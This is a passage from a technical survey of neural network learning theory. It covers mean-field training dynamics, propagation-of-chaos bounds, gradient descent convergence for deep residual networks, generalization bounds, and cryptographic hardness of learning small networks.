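f(x) = (1/m) Σ_r σ(w_r·x).

Let ρ be the distribution that puts probability 1/m on each w_r. The network's output f_ρ(x) is then the average of σ(w·x) over w drawn from ρ. This definition also works when ρ is continuous, which corresponds to infinite width. The loss is L(ρ) = ½E(f_ρ(x) − y)².

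Mixing two distributions in equal parts averages their outputs, so the loss of the mixture is at most the average of the two losses. L is therefore convex in ρ. It is not convex in the weights, as shown earlier by swapping two neurons, but that swap does not change ρ.

To see how training moves ρ, define

U_ρ(w) = E[(f_ρ(x) − y) σ(w·x)],

the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a small amount of probability at w. With the learning rate of order m that this scaling requires, gradient flow moves each neuron with velocity −∇U_ρ(w). This velocity depends on the other neurons only through ρ, so the distribution follows an equation of its own:

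∂ρ_t/∂t = ∇·(ρ_t ∇U_ρt).

This is a continuity equation, so the density at a point changes only when neurons flow in or out. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it as "distributional dynamics" and proved explicit bounds on its distance from stochastic gradient descent.

Convexity alone does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum, because neurons move continuously and cannot jump directly to where they would lower the loss. If all neurons start at the same weight vector, they have the same velocity and stay together, so even an infinitely wide network remains equivalent to a single neuron. Training can stop when ∇U is zero at every neuron, but a global minimum also requires that adding neurons elsewhere would not lower the loss.

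### The global convergence theorem

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, gave conditions under which training avoids these poor stopping points. In their setting the output weights also train, so a neuron with output weight a and hidden weights b contributes aσ(b·x). Besides a convex loss and some regularity, the theorem has three conditions:

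- **Homogeneity.** Multiplying a neuron's parameters by r must multiply its contribution by a fixed power of r. For ReLU this power is 2. A second version of the theorem covers sigmoid neurons, whose contribution scales only with the output weight.
- **A spread-out start.** The initial distribution must satisfy a separation property, which holds, for instance, if it includes neurons in every direction.
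- **Convergence.** The infinite-width training must converge to some distribution.

The limit is then a global minimiser of the loss. If the initial neurons of finite networks approach the required distribution, the networks' loss also tends to the minimum as m and t go to infinity.

The ReLU case shows how the conditions work together. If training converged to a distribution that is not optimal, U would be negative in some direction. By homogeneity, U at distance r along this direction is r² times its value at distance 1, so a neuron there moves outwards at a speed proportional to r and grows exponentially. The separation property survives training, so some neurons are always close enough to this direction to grow. Their growth changes the output, which contradicts the assumed convergence.

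The theorem gives no convergence rate because it assumes convergence instead of proving it. It also doesn't give a sufficient width, because the argument may rely on an extremely small fraction of the neurons. In 100 dimensions, only about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of a given one. An infinite-width network always contains neurons that close to the given direction, but a network with a million neurons usually has none. Chizat and Bach call their result nonquantitative, although moderate numbers of neurons were enough in their experiments, even in high dimension.

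Other work proved convergence at infinite width from a start near the target, for targets generated by finitely many neurons. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, proved a rate for targets generated by a smooth density of neurons, which must be positive everywhere and equal at opposite points. They studied ReLU networks with both layers trained and inputs uniform on the sphere in d dimensions, with d even. If the initial density is also smooth and positive and the initial loss is small enough, the loss falls at least as fast as

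t^(−(2γ+d+2)/d),

where γ measures the smoothness of the initial density and the target needs one more derivative. The theorem requires γ ≥ d/2, so the exponent is always at least 2 + 2/d in absolute value, or 2.2 in ten dimensions. Training must start near the target, and this restriction may be necessary, because finite ReLU networks can have strict local minima. In simulations with two-dimensional inputs, however, training always converged.

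### Why the simple comparison fails after time log d

Extending such results to finite width requires showing that m interacting neurons stay close to the infinite-width distribution. This property is called propagation of chaos, because neurons that start independent must remain nearly independent.

The standard proof gives each neuron i an ideal copy. The copy starts at the same weight vector but moves with the infinite-width velocity, so the copies stay independent of each other. Let Δ_i be the difference between the neuron and its copy, called the coupling error. It starts at zero. Because m neurons represent the distribution imperfectly, the two velocities differ by about 1/√m, and they differ further as the positions drift apart. If c bounds how fast the velocity changes with the positions, then

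d‖Δ‖/dt ≤ c‖Δ‖ + 1/√m,

where ‖Δ‖ is the largest coupling error. Grönwall's inequality, which solves this kind of relation, gives an error of at most exp(ct)/(c√m). With time measured in suitable units, the squared difference between the two networks' outputs is therefore of order exp(T)/m after time T.

For d = 1,000 and a squared difference of 0.01, the required widths are as follows, with other factors omitted:

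| Training time T | exp(T) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| log d ≈ 6.9 | 10³ | 10⁵ |
| 3 log d ≈ 21 | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| d = 1,000 | 10⁴³⁴ | 10⁴³⁶ |

The width is polynomial in d only if T is at most a constant multiple of log d. Staircase targets with small leaps meet this condition because they take constant time, as do some quartic polynomials, which take time log d. Single-index targets with information exponent k ≥ 3 take longer. A neuron's overlap s with the target direction again grows at a rate of about s^(k−1), so the search takes time of order d^(k/2−1). The last row of the table shows the case k = 4.

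According to *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024), later work removed the dependence on dimension from the first bounds on the distance to stochastic gradient descent, but the bounds still depended exponentially on time.

### Adding noise

Mean-field Langevin dynamics removes this exponential by adding random noise to every neuron's movement:

dw = −∇U_ρ(w) dt + λ∇log π(w) dt + √(2λ) dB.

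B is Brownian motion, λ sets the strength of the noise, and π is a reference distribution. If π is a standard Gaussian, the middle term is −λw dt, which is ordinary weight decay. At infinite width, this process minimises

L(ρ) + λ KL(ρ‖π), where KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[log(ρ/π)].

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distributions that differ strongly from π.

The time-uniform bounds depend on a log-Sobolev inequality. A distribution q satisfies this inequality with constant α > 0 if every distribution p satisfies

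KL(p‖q) ≤ (1/(2α)) E_p‖∇log(p/q)‖².

When neurons can move only continuously, the right-hand side contains the squared gradient of KL(p‖q), so the inequality is gradient dominance for distributions. The proofs apply it to the distribution proportional to π(w) exp(−U_ρ(w)/λ), towards which the noise and the drift push the neurons at each moment. If α is the same for all ρ, the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks like exp(−2αλt). Old errors then decay as new ones arise, and the squared distance between the finite network and its limit remains at most of order 1/m at all times.

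The difficulty is that α may be very small. If π is a standard Gaussian and U varies by at most 1, the standard bound is α ≥ exp(−1/λ). The guaranteed convergence time 1/(2αλ) is then about 10⁵ for λ = 0.1 and about 10⁴⁵ for λ = 0.01. Feature learning needs a small λ. A distribution of neurons concentrated around a few directions has a divergence of order d from a spread-out π, so the penalty stays small only if λ is of order 1/d. This makes the guaranteed running time, rather than the width, exponential in d.

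Proofs that take α as given also have this drawback. In *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP*, Xodarev (2025) states a time-uniform rate of 1/m for noisy training, but assumes the inequality whenever the objective is outside a convex class. Tsipory and colleagues analyse noisy training without the inequality, and their decay rate does not depend on the noise level. However, they bound the training loss for arbitrary labels and do not address test error.

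### Following each neuron's error

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, proved the first bound that covers training times polynomial in d with polynomially many neurons and no added noise. The neurons have unit-length weight vectors and fixed, equal output weights. The target is an average of finitely many "teacher" neurons with the same nonlinearity, and the network trains on n noisy examples.

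The Grönwall argument assumes that every neuron's error grows at the worst possible rate all the time. Glasgow and colleagues instead use the equation

dΔ_i/dt = D_iΔ_i − (1/m) Σ_j H_ijΔ_j + ε_i.

Apart from projections that keep the weights on the sphere, its terms are:

- D_i = −∇²U at the position of the ideal copy, called the local Hessian. It describes how a neuron's velocity changes with its own position. Errors shrink where U is convex and can grow where it is not.
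- H_ij = E[σ′(w_i·x)σ′(w_j·x) x xᵀ], the interaction term. If neuron j is displaced, the output changes, and this changes the force on neuron i.
- ε_i, which contains sampling errors of order 1/√m and 1/√n, up to powers of d, and terms quadratic in the Δ's.

A single neuron's error grows much less than the worst case suggests. For the target h_k(u·x), the velocity of the overlap is about s^(k−1), and its derivative with respect to s is (k−1)s^(k−2), which equals (k−1)/s times the velocity. A neuron that lingers near zero overlap therefore amplifies its error only slowly. Over the whole search, a small error grows by a factor of about

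(s_end/s_start)^(k−1),

or d^((k−1)/2) when s rises from 1/√d to 1. With k = 4 and d = 1,000 this is about 32,000, compared with the Grönwall factor of 10⁴³⁴.

The interaction is harder to control. On its own, it would reduce the sum of the squared errors, because the matrix formed by the H_ij has no negative eigenvalues. But neurons leave the region of small overlap with the target at different times. One neuron's error could grow as that neuron leaves, and part of it could transfer to a second neuron and grow again when the second neuron leaves. A long chain of such transfers could make the error grow exponentially, even if no single neuron amplifies its error by more than a polynomial factor.

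### The conditions and the bound

The theorem rules out such chains with two conditions on the infinite-width dynamics up to time T.

The stability condition has two parts. First, the factor by which any neuron's error can grow on its own must be at most polynomial in d and T. Second, displacing one neuron must have an average effect of at most order 1/T on the neurons still far from the teachers.

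The local convexity condition requires the local Hessian close to a teacher neuron to shrink errors at a rate of at least a constant times ‖f_ρ − f*‖, where f* is the target and the norm is the root mean squared difference over inputs. The condition allows this rate to fall to zero as the network learns. Without the condition, the best bound from the same argument grows like exp(√T), up to a constant in the exponent, which is faster than any polynomial in T. If that constant is 1, the bound is about 5 × 10¹³ for T = 1,000.

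The proof also assumes that the symmetries of the problem can map any teacher neuron to any other. This holds for two teachers at any angle, for orthogonal teachers, and for teachers evenly spaced around a circle. The constants in the bound depend on the number of teachers, or on the dimension of their span if σ is a polynomial.

Under these conditions, with high probability and for all t up to T,

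W₁(finite network, infinite-width limit) ≤ poly(d, t)/min(√m, √n),

provided that m and n exceed some polynomial in d and T. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one must move the neurons to turn one distribution into the other. A small W₁ implies a small difference between the outputs, so the finite network inherits the test error of the infinite one.

Glasgow and colleagues verified the conditions for single-index targets σ(u·x) with information exponent k ≥ 4. They assume Gaussian inputs, initial neurons uniform on the sphere, and an even polynomial σ with non-negative Hermite coefficients, so neurons that start with a negative overlap do not get stuck. The infinite-width network reaches a squared error of δ² in time of order d^(k/2−1)/δ^(k−1), though the paper's introduction gives the looser order d^(k/2). If n ≥ d^(11k) and m ≥ d^(13k), the squared difference between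 the finite network and its limit stays below 3δ² up to that time.

For k = 4 and d = 1,000, this means 10¹³² examples and 10¹⁵⁶ neurons. Both are polynomial in d, but online gradient descent on a single neuron needs only about 10⁹ examples for the same exponent. A fixed kernel needs order d^p examples for a polynomial of degree p, so the theorem improves on kernels only when p is above 11k, which is 44 here. The proof's main contribution is showing that errors need not grow exponentially. The powers of d are probably far from optimal.

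The result doesn't cover targets with exponent 2, even though they are easier to learn. For these targets, all the neurons align with the direction at about the same time, and during this period displacing one neuron affects the others too strongly for the stability condition to hold. Glasgow and colleagues expect that a time-varying condition would solve this.

### What interaction adds to staged training

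When two teacher neurons are separated by a small angle, the network's neurons may all converge to one direction between them if each is trained only to correlate with the label, independently of the others. When the neurons interact, those that have fitted part of the target reduce the remaining error, which can push the others towards the part still missing. The bound of Glasgow and colleagues allows for this effect because it applies to ordinary gradient flow on the squared loss, without separate stages or new random biases.

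Interaction also matters when the target is g(u·x), where g is unknown and differs from the network's σ. Staged proofs fit g by training the output weights afterwards. With fixed output weights, the neurons must spread out so that their average reproduces g. Mean-field equations can describe this, but the theorem does not cover it, because local convexity fails unless the final neurons lie at finitely many points. The theorem also excludes teachers distributed along a continuous curve.

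In simulations, these restrictions did not seem to matter. Glasgow and colleagues compared networks of different widths that shared some of their initial neurons, looking for a multi-index target on which narrow networks would fail to follow wide ones. They found none, even among mismatched functions, staircases and other targets that violate the assumptions.

The restriction to unit-length weights matters. With free weight lengths, homogeneous neurons and k > 2, the infinite-width network can learn through rare neurons that start with an overlap of d^(−1/k). These make up only about exp(−d^(1−2/k)) of all neurons, but they grow to dominate the output in time of order d^(1−2/k). A network of polynomial width has no such neurons and takes time of order d^(k/2−1). For k = 4 and d = 1,000, the two times are about 32 and 1,000, so the infinite-width limit no longer describes the finite network.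 Training unbounded output weights causes the same problem.

### Bounds for all times without noise

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, replaced local convexity and symmetry with a condition on the speed of learning. Let R(t) be the excess risk of the infinite-width network at time t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the local Hessian is at most a constant C times √R(t), because it is an average of the remaining error times a second derivative. The local Hessians can therefore amplify errors by at most

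exp(C ∫ √R(t) dt)

over the whole of training. This is finite if R(t) falls faster than 1/t².

The coupling errors can still grow with time, because new sampling errors keep occurring. The proof therefore bounds only the difference between the outputs, which is why the title refers to "weak" propagation of chaos. This is easier because neurons can drift far in directions that hardly affect the output. For example, suppose that dX/dt = −hX + e√h with X = 0 at the start, where X is a position error and hX² is its effect on the squared output. X tends to e/√h, which is 1 for e = 0.01 and h = 0.0001, but hX² never exceeds e² = 0.0001, however small h is.

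This argument controls the network up to a time of order m^(1/6), up to other factors. After that, the proof uses the fact that gradient flow never increases the loss, so both the finite network and its limit stay close to the target. If R(t) falls like t^(−c) with c > 2, the squared difference between their outputs is at most

poly(d)/m^(min(1, c/6))

at all times. For c = 3 it shrinks like 1/√m, and for c ≥ 6 like 1/m. The full theorem also covers finite samples and step sizes. A number of neurons, examples and steps polynomial in d and 1/ε is then enough for an excess risk of ε. An asymptotic result from 2020 had a similar condition on the loss but let the width go to infinity before the time, so it did not have to control the quadratic error terms.

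The weights no longer have to lie on the sphere, but without that constraint the nonlinearity must be smooth, which excludes ReLU. The target can involve a continuous distribution of neurons. The theorem assumes fixed output weights. Glasgow and Bruna expect the result to hold when these are trained too, but have not checked every detail.

The new condition also limits the initial search to a time of about log d, because the bound on the amplification grows exponentially while R(t) stays near 1. That is long enough for many targets with information exponent 2, which the 2025 application excluded. But for exponent 4 the search takes time of order d, so the bound becomes exponential in d again.

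One must also prove that the infinite-width network learns fast enough. The rate given by Chizat, Colombo and colleagues is always faster than 1/t², but it holds for ReLU networks with both layers trained, a case the finite-width theorem does not cover. Glasgow and Bruna trained such networks with 32,768 neurons on 128-dimensional inputs, and the integral of √R(t) levelled off for all four targets they tried. With two-dimensional inputs, the integral kept growing for the least smooth target, for which the predicted rate is exactly 1/t².

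## General guarantees beyond the kernel regime and what remains unproved

Existing proofs of feature learning assume that the target function has a convenient structure, such as a polynomial that depends on only a few directions of the input. Without this assumption or a nearly fixed kernel, the known guarantees are much weaker. For training, they usually show that gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is small, but the loss there may not be. The sharpest general bounds on test error depend on the trained weights.

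### Almost every start avoids degenerate weights

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, analysed gradient descent on the squared loss for a broad family of deep networks in which each layer adds its output to its input. The layers may consist of feedforward, convolutional or attention blocks. The family includes pre-normalised transformers, a version of the large language model architecture that rescales each block's input to a standard size.

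The theorem assumes that the training inputs have a joint probability density. Every block must be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near each point. Tanh, GELU, softmax and layer normalisation qualify, but ReLU does not. The blocks and their derivatives may grow at most polynomially with the weights. One layer must also be wide. In a transformer, the last feedforward block can meet this requirement by having more than nd neurons, where n is the number of examples and both inputs and outputs have d coordinates. All other layers can be narrow. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 examples of 3,072 coordinates each, the wide layer would need about 154 million neurons.

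The proof uses the matrix J of output gradients, which has one row for each output coordinate of each example and one column for each weight. The tangent kernel's matrix on the training inputs is JJᵀ, and its smallest eigenvalue μ is positive exactly when the rows of J are linearly independent. The determinant of JJᵀ is an analytic function of the weights and inputs, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of volume zero, just as the product pq is zero only on the two axes. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights and inputs for which the rows are independent, because they are then independent for almost every choice. For a GELU block, Wang finds such a choice by multiplying one input by n different small factors and expanding GELU as a power series. The leading term of the relevant determinant is then a product of nonzero factors.

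Gradient descent must also avoid the degenerate weights at every later step. It could reach them from many starting points only if the update mapped a region of positive volume to a set of volume zero. Wang shows that this can happen for at most finitely many learning rates in the permitted range. For any other learning rate, the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches degenerate weights after k steps has volume zero, and so does the union of these sets over all k. After an arbitrarily small rescaling of the layers, μ is therefore positive at every step for almost every starting point.

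### Why a positive eigenvalue is not enough

Let F be the average training loss, and μ_k the eigenvalue at step k. The gradient then satisfies

‖∇F‖² ≥ (2μ_k/n) F,

and step k multiplies the loss by at most 1 − 2η(1 − ηB/2)μ_k/n, where η is the learning rate and B bounds the curvature of the loss. If μ_k stayed above a positive constant, the loss would fall geometrically. But μ_k may shrink during training. If the factors were 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, each would be below 1, yet their product would never fall below 1/2.

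Wang therefore concludes only that gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient's norm is at most a chosen ε. The inequality then bounds the loss by nε²/(2μ), which can be too large to be useful. With n = 1,000 examples, ε = 0.01 and μ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 50,000.

A shrinking eigenvalue can also slow training that succeeds. In 2023, Weihang Xu and Simon Du studied networks trained to learn a single ReLU neuron, with Gaussian inputs and the loss averaged over the whole input distribution. Gradient descent converges exponentially fast when the network has one neuron, but with two or more, the loss still converges to zero and is of order 1/T³ after T steps. They also proved a lower bound of this order for gradient flow from random initialisation.

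A rough calculation gives the same rate. Suppose two neurons have weight vectors that add up to the target's but point a small angle θ to either side of it. Their output is wrong only on inputs where one neuron is active and the other is not. These make up a fraction of order θ of the inputs, and the error on them is of order θ, so the loss is of order θ³. Its derivative is of order θ², so θ falls like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³. The squared gradient is of order θ⁴, which is smaller than the loss by a factor θ, so gradient dominance fails near the solution. Reducing the loss by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the training time by about ten, whereas with one neuron it adds a fixed amount.

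Wang's theorem also requires the weights to stay in a bounded region, because B grows with them. The proof compares the weights W with some stationary point W*, and requires a constant ρ such that

∇F(W)·(W − W*) ≥ −ρ‖∇F(W)‖²

wherever the gradient's norm exceeds ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every smooth loss satisfies this with ρ = r/ε in a ball of radius r. With this default value, however, the region grows like 1/ε and the permitted learning rate shrinks like a power of ε. Under further assumptions on the scale of the weights and the loss, the permitted learning rate depends on the depth and on the narrower side of each weight matrix, but not on the largest width.

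### Global minima that training may miss

The gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(u − y)/n, where u contains the predictions and y the labels. If the rows of J are linearly independent, the gradient is zero only when u = y. Wang concludes that every stationary point outside the degenerate set fits all the training data and is a global minimum.

Gradient descent can converge to a degenerate point without reaching it. This happens, for example, in a model with a single weight w, output w² − w⁴ and label −1. The tangent kernel is zero only at w = 0 and w ≈ ±0.71. If w starts at a nonzero value between −0.71 and 0.71, small gradient steps move it towards 0, where the loss is 1/2, although the kernel stays positive at every step. If w starts outside this interval, it approaches ±1.27 and the loss goes to zero.

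The theorem gives no bound on test error. Like the convergence theorem of Du and colleagues, it holds for any labels, including random ones. It covers only gradient descent on the full data set with a fixed learning rate, and Wang leaves stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon to future work.

### Keeping the eigenvalue away from zero

Geometric convergence requires a lower bound on μ throughout training. Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, derive such a bound within a region of radius r around the initial weights. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue starts at λ and the kernel changes by at most C per unit of distance in weight space, the PL inequality holds in the region with constant λ − Cr. Liu and colleagues use the same mechanism, but they also prove that the weights stay in the region if it is large enough. Aich and colleagues assume this for a fixed step size.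 Their earlier work proved it only for decreasing steps, with slower than geometric convergence.

The assumption is easy to monitor. On a two-class MNIST task, Aich and colleagues tracked the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, the distance from the initial weights, and the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss. With a step size of 0.001, a network of width 1,024 left the region and its weights drifted by 1.87. Halving the step size reduced the drift to 0.158, and the ratio then stayed well above zero. Such measurements can show that a run meets the conditions, but cannot predict it before training.

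Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, do prove convergence for networks in which some neurons move far. They multiply the output of neuron j by √λ_j, where

λ_j = q/m + (1 − q)p_j.

Here m is the width, q is between 0 and 1, and the p_j are fixed shares that add up to 1, apart from a small correction at finite width. At q = 1, this is the usual 1/√m scaling. With q = 1/2 and p_j proportional to 1/j², the first neuron's multiplier is about 0.55 at every width, compared with 0.01 for every neuron in a symmetric network of 10,000 neurons. A neuron's speed is proportional to its multiplier, so the leading neurons still move substantially as the network widens.

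The tangent kernel splits into a part with equal weights q/m and a part with weights (1 − q)p_j. The second part can change a lot, but it never has a negative eigenvalue, so adding it cannot make the smallest eigenvalue of the sum lower than that of the first part. The first part changes only as much as the neurons move on average. This average movement is proportional to the mean of the √λ_j, which is at most 1/√m because the λ_j sum to 1. A few neurons can therefore move far while the first part stays almost fixed.

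Caron and colleagues prove that, when only the hidden weights are trained, the loss under gradient flow falls at least as fast as exp(−qλ0t/2), where λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected initial kernel matrix. For smooth nonlinearities, a width of order n⁴/(λ0⁴q²δ) is enough, apart from factors that come from the scaling of the inputs. They also prove a version for ReLU.

Their definition of feature learning is weak, as they acknowledge. It requires only that the hidden features, weighted by the λ_j, change by a fraction that does not vanish as m grows, whether or not the change helps prediction. They prove that this happens after one gradient step if q < 1, the nonlinearity is increasing, and the labels have continuous noise. The guaranteed training speed comes only from the nearly fixed part of the kernel, so the theorem does not show that the moving features help.

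The evidence for such a benefit is experimental. Caron and colleagues trained networks with 2,000 neurons on 100 examples generated by a single ReLU neuron in ten dimensions. Training error fell close to zero under all the scalings, but the asymmetric networks predicted new inputs much better than the symmetric one, which did poorly.

### When uniform convergence fails

Most general bounds on test error use uniform convergence. They show that, with high probability, training and test error are close for every function in a class, including the one that training selects. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter proved that this approach can fail even when the class contains only functions that training produces from typical data sets.

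The example is a linear classifier. An input with label y = ±1 is the sum of a signal part 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/n, and a noise part z, which is Gaussian in D dimensions with squared length about 32. One gradient step from zero on n training examples gives the weight vector w = Σ_i y_i x_i. On a new example, y(w·x) is 4 plus an error of typical size 32√(n/D). If D = 1000n, this error is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on fewer than one new example in 10,000.

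Reversing the noise part of every training example, while keeping the signal and the label, gives a data set exactly as likely as the original. Each altered example's own noise contributes about −32 to y(w·x), which brings the total to about −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. Any collection of data sets with total probability above one half must contain both a data set and its noise-reversed version. A uniform bound over the collection must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1 between training and test error, although the real gap is almost zero.

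Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons that had learned to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The network had low test error, but when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified the moved points. They also found that several norm-based bounds grew with the number of MNIST training examples, while the test error fell.

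Two replies in 2020 changed the approach. Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy compared the trained predictor with a simpler surrogate, applied uniform convergence to the surrogate, and bounded the difference between the two. In the linear example, removing the noise part of w gives a surrogate that depends only on the signal. Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro considered only predictors that fit the training data exactly. This excludes the bad pair in the example, because w does not fit the altered data. They showed for a linear regression problem that this restricted form of uniform convergence can explain good predictions where the ordinary form cannot.

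The counterexample also does not rule out ordinary uniform convergence on other distributions. The margin proofs use it successfully when the tangent features separate the classes. Algorithmic stability arguments do not need uniform convergence, but their bounds for wide networks cover only nearly convex training close to the initial weights.

### Bounds that need the trained weights

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, proved a uniform-convergence bound that does not require small movements or a particular target. It covers two-layer networks with ReLU or any other nonlinearity of bounded slope. For unit-length inputs and one output, the gap between test and training loss is at most of order

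(‖v‖/n) √(Σ_j Σ_i σ(w_j(0)·x_i)²) + (1/√n) Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j(0)‖ + √(log(1/δ)/n),

up to logarithms. Here v contains the trained output weights, and w_j(0) and w_j are the initial and trained weight vectors of neuron j. The loss must be bounded and must not change too quickly with the prediction.

The sum in the middle term is the path norm of the movement. Earlier bounds used the product of ‖v‖ and the total distance that the hidden weights moved. This product is never smaller than the path norm, and the two are equal if all neurons have equal output weights and move equally far. If 10,000 neurons have equal output weights but only one moves, the path norm is 100 times smaller than the product. The new bound therefore improves most on earlier ones when training changes a few neurons a lot.

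The proof groups functions by how far a neuron has moved, doubling the distance from one group to the next. Within each group, it divides the change in the neuron's output by the distance moved, which gives functions of bounded complexity. Because the number of groups grows logarithmically with the distance, combining all groups and all m neurons adds only a logarithmic factor. For ReLU, Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the complexity of networks with given limits on the total movement and the output weights. This lower bound matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so a substantially better bound would require more information about the trained network than these limits.

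They computed the bound, with all constants, for two-layer ReLU networks on two tasks:

| Task | Training images | Largest width |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 262,144 |
| CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile | 10,000 | 131,072 |

The bound stayed below 1 at every width, while each earlier bound in the comparison exceeded 1 in at least some settings. The largest MNIST network has more than 200 million weights, or about 20,000 per training image. But a bound below 1 is a modest standard for a two-class task, since random guessing has an error rate of 0.5. Both tasks are also much easier than classifying all ten classes.

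In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed bounds of roughly 16% to 22% for a two-class version of MNIST. Their bounds apply to networks with random noise in the trained weights, and they chose the noise to make the bound small. Lei and Xie's bound applies to the trained network itself.

We can compute the first sum in the formula at initialisation, but the norm of v and the path norm require the trained weights. We can therefore use the bound to certify a trained network, but not to predict whether training will find one with a small path norm. A complete guarantee would also need a proof that gradient descent keeps these norms small for a given kind of data.

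### Why no theorem can cover every small network

Some restriction on the target is unavoidable. In 2022, Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm learns every ReLU network of polynomial size with two hidden layers. This holds even for Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels. It also holds when the algorithm may return any predictor, so training a wider network does not avoid the difficulty.

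A theorem that guaranteed low test error for all such targets, with polynomial width, sample size and number of steps, would provide this kind of algorithm and therefore contradict the assumption. Theorems on training error are not affected, because a network can fit its training examples without learning the target.

Amit Daniely, Nathan Srebro and Gal Vardi proved in 2023, under another cryptographic assumption, that learning networks with two hidden layers remains hard even with random noise added to the target's weights, so the hardness is not confined to rare choices of weights. With one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, polynomial-time algorithms exist for any fixed number of target neurons, but the exponent of d in their running time grows with that number.

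Gradient methods can also fail to learn functions that a modest network can compute. One example is the parity of an unknown subset of d coordinates, each ±1, where the label is the product of the chosen coordinates. A ReLU network with about d neurons can compute it, but Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that the average gradient hardly depends on which subset is correct. Its variation over the 2^d subsets is at most of order 2^(−d/2) relative to the size of the network's gradients. For d = 50 that is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so a small amount of noise in the gradient obscures which subset is correct.

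The limit depends on this noise. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent with precise single-example gradients can learn anything learnable in polynomial time, including parities. Their proof uses a specially designed network and initial weights that make gradient descent simulate another algorithm, so the result does not apply to standard networks.

### Sampling a network instead of training it

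Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, characterise which targets wide networks can learn from polynomially many examples if computing time does not matter. They sample a network from a Gibbs posterior instead of training one. This distribution multiplies the probability of each set of random initial weights by exp(−mβF), where F is the training loss and β controls how strongly the data affect the distribution.

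Their measure of a target's complexity is its reduced entropy,

s = −(1/m) log P(a random network of width m has test error at most ε),

in the limit of large m. If s = 5, for example, a random network with 1,000 neurons per layer has a probability of about exp(−5000) of being accurate. The inputs are uniform on the corners of a d-dimensional cube, the depth is fixed, and the output scaling is 1/m. The nonlinearity must be bounded, which excludes ReLU. The following conditions are then equivalent, up to small changes in the accuracy:

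- The infinite-width posterior learns the target from a number of examples polynomial in d.
- The posterior at some polynomial width does so.
- A network with polynomially many neurons and weights of polynomial size computes the target accurately.
- The reduced entropy is polynomial in d.

To show that a small network implies low reduced entropy, Vaintrob and Hänni replace each of its neurons with many slightly noisy copies. Only a few averages of the copies' weights have to be close to prescribed values, so the probability of drawing such a wide network is not too small. To show the converse, that low reduced entropy implies a small network, they select polynomially many neurons from the infinite-width solution. They keep each neuron's components in the few directions in which the data have changed the neurons, and redraw its other components at random. The resulting network has almost the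 same output as the infinite one on every input.

A classical result shows that polynomially many examples determine a small network accurately enough for an exhaustive search to find a good predictor. The new result shows that sampling from an infinitely wide network does as well, without limiting the network's size. Vaintrob and Hänni compare small networks with small Boolean circuits only as motivation, because their constructions do not preserve depth.

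The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds typical samples from the posterior. Parities, for example, satisfy all four conditions, but gradient methods with moderate noise cannot learn them. Efficient sampling from the posterior is also impossible in general under standard cryptographic assumptions, because networks of sufficient fixed depth can compute pseudorandom functions, which no polynomial-time method can predict from examples.

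### What a complete theory would still have to prove

**Joint training.** A theorem is still missing for polynomial targets that depend on a few directions of a d-dimensional Gaussian input. It would show that training all layers together from ordinary random weights reaches any small excess risk ε, with width, sample size and number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε, and with fewer examples than a fixed kernel needs. Margalit Glasgow proved such a result for XOR on ±1 inputs. Zhang and colleagues proved a near-optimal theorem for many polynomials, but only for training one layer at a time. Glasgow and Bruna's polynomial-time mean-field bounds assume fixed output weights. Wang's result allows all layers to train but guarantees only a small gradient.

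**Non-Gaussian data.** When the input coordinates are independent Gaussians, an irrelevant coordinate has no systematic relation to the label. In real data, an irrelevant coordinate may be correlated with a relevant one, and the gradient then also points towards the irrelevant one. Zhang and colleagues only conjecture that their theorem extends to some non-Gaussian inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li allow any input distribution, but only for targets made of a simple signal and a small correction built from that signal. We still lack a condition that can be checked on real data and guarantees that gradient descent finds the relevant directions for a broad class of targets.

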